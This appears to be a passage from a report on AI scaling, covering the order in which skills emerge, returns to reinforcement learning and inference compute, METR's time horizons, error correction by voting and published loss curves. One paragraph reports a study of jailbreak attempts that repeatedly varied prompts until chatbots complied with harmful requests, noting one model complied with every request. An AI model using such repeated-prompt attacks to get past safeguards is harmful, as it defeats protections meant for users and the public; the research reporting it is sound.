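Although the timing of a skill varies with the seed, models acquire different skills in a fairly stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from four model families on 91 simple tasks. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training data differed. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed 80%. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 means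 an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

Copying came first, followed by tasks such as putting words in capitals, then forming plurals and other word forms, then translation. Multistep arithmetic was among the last. Some tasks combined two others, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form and putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in 3 before both. Michaud's simple theory treats skills as independent, so it would need an extra assumption to explain why combined skills usually appear no earlier than their parts.

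Skills can emerge in a stable order even when their timing is random, if some are much harder than others. In Baherwani's first artificial task, every output depended on the same number of bits, so all were about equally hard, and runs with different seeds learned them in different orders. Copying and multistep arithmetic differ so much in difficulty that chance rarely reverses the order in which they are learned.

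The researchers could also predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without testing the model on that task along the way. They compared the model's internal activity on the task with its activity on others, and assumed that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. Across models, the predictions accounted for an average of 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy over time. The method requires the other tasks' learning curves and a model that can already do the combined task, so it can't predict the first appearance of a skill.

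The order was much less consistent when the researchers measured when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. A weak model whose best score is very low can reach half of it early without being able to do the task. The correlation was also lower between very different models, falling to 0.64 between Pythia's 410-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. A small model's history can therefore suggest which simple skills a larger one will acquire next, but not how much compute the larger model will need to learn them.

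## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: returns to compute after pretraining

After pretraining, developers can spend more compute on a language model in two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The other is to increase inference compute, which the finished model uses each time it answers, by having it write out a longer chain of reasoning first or make many separate attempts.

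### The o1 charts

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

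A logarithmic trend in accuracy would eventually pass 100%, but a power law in the error never does. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. If the relation is logarithmic, the next three tenfold increases would take accuracy to 80%, 95% and an impossible 110%. If the error follows a power law, each tenfold increase removes 30% of the remaining error, so accuracy rises to 75.5%, 83% and 88%. A logarithmic trend in accuracy must therefore bend eventually, and may be just the middle of an S-curve.

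A logarithmic trend can arise because problems differ widely in how much reasoning they need. If as many problems need 1,000 to 10,000 tokens as need 10,000 to 100,000, each tenfold increase in reasoning length makes the same number of additional problems solvable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a more detailed model, in which reasoning is a partly random search through a network of skills.

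### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and a 99.5% chance within 50. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.9, so that chance falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

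Progress on whole sets of problems is slower. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage for the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. For most models and tasks, coverage c roughly followed

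c = e^(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative constants. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share is close to −a·k^b, which is a power law in the number of attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that exponential progress on every problem can add up to a power law because of the hardest problems. For example, in a set where the share of problems with a success chance below p is √p, a tenth of the problems have a chance below 1%, and a hundredth have a chance below 0.01%. The average chance is one in three, so the table compares this set with a single problem that the model solves a third of the time.

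| Attempts | Chance that the single problem is still unsolved | Share of the mixed set still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | practically zero | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.9% |

After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a success chance below about 1/k. About √(1/k) of the problems in this set have a chance that low, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−0.5). More generally, if the share of problems with a chance below p is proportional to p^b when p is small, the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this, and also that under mild conditions a power law can arise only from such a tail of hard problems.

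They checked the explanation against Brown's results for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and against attempts to get chatbots to comply with harmful requests by repeatedly varying the prompt. Individual problems and prompts followed the exponential formula. Most of the models also had the required tail of low success chances. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. Without that tail, the overall success rate of attacks on it rose faster than a power law, as the theory predicts.

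This resembles the theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which many separately learned skills add up to a smooth loss curve. Each problem's chance of being solved follows an S-curve when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, rising from 10% to 90% as attempts increase about 22-fold. The average over many problems is smooth because these rises happen at different points.

More attempts do not help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. None of the Pythia models solved any problem in a set from programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage also does not account for the difficulty of recognizing the correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to judge answers,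 the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Code is easier to check because tests can show whether it works. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The contest's grader identified the working programs. Without such a checker, performance can level off long before coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

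### ScaleRL and the ceiling

Progress in reinforcement learning also depends on the success chance p. In one common method, the model makes a group of 16 attempts at each problem, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem. When p is 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. When p is 10%, 81% do, but when p reaches 99%, all 16 attempts succeed in 85% of groups. This gives some reason to expect progress to be slow at first, then faster, then slow again.

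Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the curve in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They fitted the average success rate R with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

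R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the team's recommended training recipe, B was about 2. At that value, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain as compute grows ninefold, and further compute adds little. Pretraining loss, by contrast, falls steadily over many orders of magnitude of compute.

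The team tested many of the best choices separately before combining them into ScaleRL. The team's largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for turning rewards into parameter updates | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
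| A larger model | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| More problems per training step | Slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
| Longer reasoning (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
| Continuing to generate attempts while the model is being updated | Much faster, with a similar ceiling |
| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | Little difference |

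A developer who compares recipes only in short runs may therefore choose one that later falls behind. But the distinction between changes to the ceiling and changes to speed is less clear than the table suggests. When the team removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For example, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

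The ceiling is as hard to measure as the floor in a pretraining law. Most of Khatri's forecasts extended only to twice the compute used in the fit, and over such a short range a curve with a ceiling can look much like one without. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a logarithmic line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

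A better pretrained model gains more from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining improved faster. For the smallest model compared, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. At larger amounts of compute, extra pretraining had diminishing returns and the model was already good enough to learn from its own attempts.

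### More reliable or more capable?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. With 1,024 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the first rate to 60% but cuts the second to 0.01%, average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 1,024 attempts falls to about 10%.

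Cheng and colleagues found this pattern often, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. They also compared how one model solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model used in 1% of its answers would be absent from a set of 16 about 85% of the time.

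Training can be valuable even if it only makes a model use its existing strategies more often. If training raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%, the original model would need about nine attempts to have the same chance of producing a correct answer, and the user would need a way to pick it out.

### The change in slope after o1

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the scores of record-setting models with and without reasoning training. The line for models without it, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year.

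The reasoning line also started almost 5 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, a lead of nearly three years at that pace.

Reasoning training may not have caused all of this. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first o1 models came out. In its 2026 report on the acceleration, Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so the trend does not show how much each contributed. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit the data well. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there are no later non-reasoning models for comparison. Improvements in pretraining also contribute to the 14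 points a year.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. It appeared in three measures that rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. But this measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

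Developers started using a different method with its own returns, much as Go programmers did when they adopted a new search method in 2006. This was not a threshold in compute, because the old method did not begin to work differently at some critical amount of compute. No one could have predicted the change by extending the older ECI line.

Reinforcement learning may still have depended on models reaching a threshold of ability. It needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and pretraining gradually raises the chance of success. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that earlier models produced such weak answers that it made more sense to improve the models than to generate more answers. Researchers could therefore have had some warning that reinforcement learning was becoming practical by tracking how often pretrained models solved hard problems.

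Some of the faster progress may be temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a 27-fold increase would have made the two equal. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that if such jumps continued every few months, reinforcement learning would soon take up most of the available training compute, perhaps within a year. Compute for reinforcement learning could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

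If returns are logarithmic, that slowdown would sharply reduce yearly improvement. Compute that grows tenfold every four months gives three equal steps of improvement a year, while compute that grows fourfold a year gives only 0.6 of a step. The ECI showed no clear slowdown by September 2026. The trend line had reached 165 by then and no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, but that score was still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval.

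### What a result costs

Because returns are logarithmic, the best results require a great deal of compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Toby Ord complains that OpenAI's charts seem to show healthy progress until the reader notices that the horizontal axis is logarithmic, which is very unusual. On a linear axis, the curve would flatten quickly.

In OpenAI's own tests, o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 AIME problems with one answer per problem, 12.5 with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 13.9 when another model ranked 1,000 answers. Each step gained 1.4 problems, but the first took 63 extra answers per problem and the second took 936 more, as well as a different way of choosing among them. Longer reasoning also takes more time. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, o1 took 70 hours to attempt 400 public puzzles that GPT-4o attempted in 30 minutes.

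Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 90% fall in the cost of a unit of inference over 18 months, or a factor of about 4.6 a year. At that rate, in the earlier example where each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points, a user with a constant budget would gain 15 points every 18 months. A user who wanted those points immediately would have to pay ten times as much. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect total spending on inference to keep growing, because lower prices and better models encourage people to use AI more often and for longer tasks.

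A cheap model given several attempts can also solve more problems than an expensive model given one. In Brown's 2024 comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Buyers deciding whether an AI agent is worth its cost also need to know what people would achieve with the same money. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress on a task. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

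METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI judge to estimate the work behind each record. From this, it estimated that a further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500, and that this cost had stayed stable as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

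METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 for AI use and computer time, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The newer models kept finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain. By the end, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Human progress per dollar stayed roughly constant while the agents' progress slowed, so people did better with large budgets.

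| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Expenditure horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, which METR probably underestimated because it left out most background research and discussion. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and METR did not deduct the rest. The agents also ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a more efficient set-up to lower the cost but probably not to increase the largest speed-up.

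Running an agent twice would not necessarily double its progress. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they do well at first and then run out of improvements to make. In this experiment, the agents mostly adjusted training settings, while people more often changed the model's design. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Opus 5, which scores about 4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the ECI. If an agent's returns no longer diminished faster than a person's, the two curves might never cross, in which case the agent would have no expenditure horizon.

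## Long tasks: error rates, task length and error correction

The longer an agent works, the more chances it has to make a mistake that ruins the result. Small differences in accuracy can therefore lead to large differences in the length of task an agent can finish.

### From accuracy per step to task length

As with short answers in which every token must be right, an agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the agent finishes half the time:

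n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

Suppose errors are independent and any error fails the task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time then has a 50% chance of completing a task of between 6 and 7 steps. At 99% the length is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. When errors are rare, this length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

A test of single steps would barely show this progress. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it raises the chance of finishing a 500-step task from 0.7% to 61%. The length of task a model can complete grows smoothly as its error rate falls, and a job of fixed length becomes feasible once the model can handle tasks that long.

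The formula assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If an agent with an error rate of 1% notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it can manage 693 steps instead of 69, the same improvement it would get from lowering its error rate to 0.1%.

### METR's time horizons

Real tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from a few seconds of work, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, to many hours, such as rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

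Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the team fitted the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually work several times faster than people.

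The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240).

Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) retested 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the record time horizon by March 2026 at about 12 hours, set by Claude Opus 4.6.

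METR updated the trend again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update covers much longer tasks and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

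| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
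| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | | Faisal |

Pretraining compute alone probably can't explain this growth. If the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, a seven-month doubling time means the error rate halves every seven months. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the error rate would have to fall as roughly compute^−0.74. A doubling time of 3.6 months would need an exponent of about −1.4. The reducible pretraining loss falls only as compute^−0.15 to compute^−0.18. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and better recovery from mistakes probably account for much of the difference.

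Kwa and colleagues found some direct evidence of better recovery in samples of failed runs. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early twice as often.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks which take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't explain why the horizon then doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, since both models' horizons were well above 30 minutes.

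### When the tasks are too short

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails some tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which left few failures to fit a curve to and produced the wide interval in the table. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task set.

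Longer tasks take many hours of human work to calibrate. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. A working month is about 167 hours, so 15 attempts at a month-long task would take about as many hours as all the human attempts in the 2025 study. The November set has much longer tasks, and most of its human times are also estimates.

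Errors in these human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter and progress look slower than they are.

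Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam calculated horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June, so horizons on everyday work may also be growing more slowly.

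### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the step-by-step formula explains METR's data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, as a radioactive sample decays:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h).

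Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model also predicts horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise.

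People did not fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the squaring rule predicts only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for the 12-hour prediction, which does not follow from the rule.)

In February 2026 Ord concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong for AI too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new evidence came from fitting METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

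chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had about 0.37. Newer models had a lower failure rate throughout the task, but their k had barely changed.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, which fits about as well as the constant rate. It treats the model and the task as opponents, much as Elo ratings treat two chess players, and uses the task's length as its strength. In the simplest version, a model with a 50% horizon of h succeeds at a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is also the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

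| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 (AI) | Task as opponent | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 11% | 22% |

The curves differ most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant failure rate, 24 minutes if tasks are like opponents, and 2 minutes with the Weibull curve. METR's own curve fits its data slightly better than the Weibull does, but Ord says there are too few data to choose between them. A business that needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from the 50% trend how long a task an agent can handle.

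The failure rate can fall during a task even if agents don't get more reliable as they work. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the agents still on course after several hours are mostly those with easier tasks. METR found strong evidence of this variation in GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Many failures that look like bad luck therefore occur because the agent can't do the task.

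### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed this variation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by making every step equally easy. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn the models received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required only accurate execution, without knowledge or planning.

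Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more often the model got the next turn wrong. A language model learns to continue text in a way that matches what came before, so a record full of mistakes may make further mistakes more likely.

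Making the models larger did not stop earlier errors from raising later error rates, but letting them reason before answering helped a lot. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the effect appeared in models that answered directly, while the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed relatively stable when they reasoned first. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single reply, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432.

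These results and the falling failure rate in METR's data can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A model may become less accurate as its mistakes accumulate, while the average failure rate over a varied set of tasks falls because the model fails early on the hardest tasks.

### Error correction as a threshold

An unreliable system can become reliable by doing each step several times and taking a vote. If attempts are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three attempts and 99.97% with 11. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 35% with three attempts and 2% with 101. When there are two possible answers, voting helps only if each attempt is right more than 50% of the time. With many possible answers, it can work below 50% as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

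The mathematician John von Neumann studied the harder case in which the parts that count the votes also make mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), he asked how a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes failed. Suppose each input to a three-way vote is wrong with probability q, and the voting part reverses the result with probability ε. The output is wrong with probability

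ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³).

With ε at 1%, the error rate of a signal that starts out mostly right settles at about 1.03% and stays there through any number of further rounds of voting. Without voting, a signal that passes through 100 parts, each with a 1% error rate, would be wrong 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This works only if ε is below 1/6. If a signal is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, each round multiplies that advantage by 1.5 × (1 − 2ε). This factor is greater than 1 when ε is below 1/6, so the advantage grows until it reaches a stable level. Above 1/6, the advantage shrinks each round until the signal carries no information.

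### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

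The team asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position and the strategy to follow, but not the full history, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate in the text. The team discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It counted each remaining reply as a vote for a move and kept asking until one move was three votes ahead of every other.

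If each attempt is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer is first to a lead of k votes with probability

p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The model's error rate was about 0.2% per move. At that rate, with a single attempt at each move, it would have a 50% chance of getting through about 346 moves without an error. If each move were instead chosen by vote, requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would give a 1.5% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99% chance. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

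This took about three million requests and cost a few thousand dollars, or around a tenth of a cent per request. Much longer tasks would need only slightly more voting per step. A lead of four votes would be enough for a billion steps, because each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong decision about 500 times less likely. But the number of votes needed rises steeply as accuracy falls toward 50%. The table shows the voting needed for a 99% chance of completing the same puzzle.

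| Chance that each attempt is right | Lead required | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 11 |
| 60% | 46 | 230 |
| 51% | 462 | 23,100 |
| 50% or less | impossible | |

If accuracy improved smoothly from just below 50% to 90%, such a system would therefore go from certain failure to success using a modest amount of compute.

Correlated errors weaken this result. The formula assumes that attempts fail independently, but a model may misread the same situation in the same way every time. If that happened at even one of the million steps, more votes would not correct the mistake. GPT-5 consistently failed a third of METR's two-hour tasks, which suggests that such repeated errors are common on realistic work. Voting among different models would help only where the models make different errors.

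Voting also requires steps whose answers a program can compare. This is easy in the Towers of Hanoi, where correct answers to a step are identical, but two good plans for an experiment may share few sentences. A developer can ask a model to review such work instead, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that models told to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, and a reviewer fixes half of those but spoils 1% of the correct ones. The error rate then rises from 1% to about 1.5%. At a 1% error rate, review helps only if the reviewer is more than 99 times as likely to fix a wrong step as to spoil a correct one.

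Some of the November tasks had results that no program could check. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, and Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

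## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Task-based tests become less useful once models can do nearly all the tasks, as METR found with its set of 228 tasks. But pretraining loss can keep falling long after a model has passed every exam, and any text the model has not seen can be used to measure it. AI companies rarely publish their loss figures, partly because competitors can use them to see how their own models compare. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within two weeks of each other in late 2026, during a debate about whether developers should agree to stop at certain levels of loss.

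### Abilities along OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published its figures first, on November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all the models on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it compactly, because a token it predicted with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to record. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the average number of bits per token.

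| Point on OpenAI's curve | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Models begin solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 |

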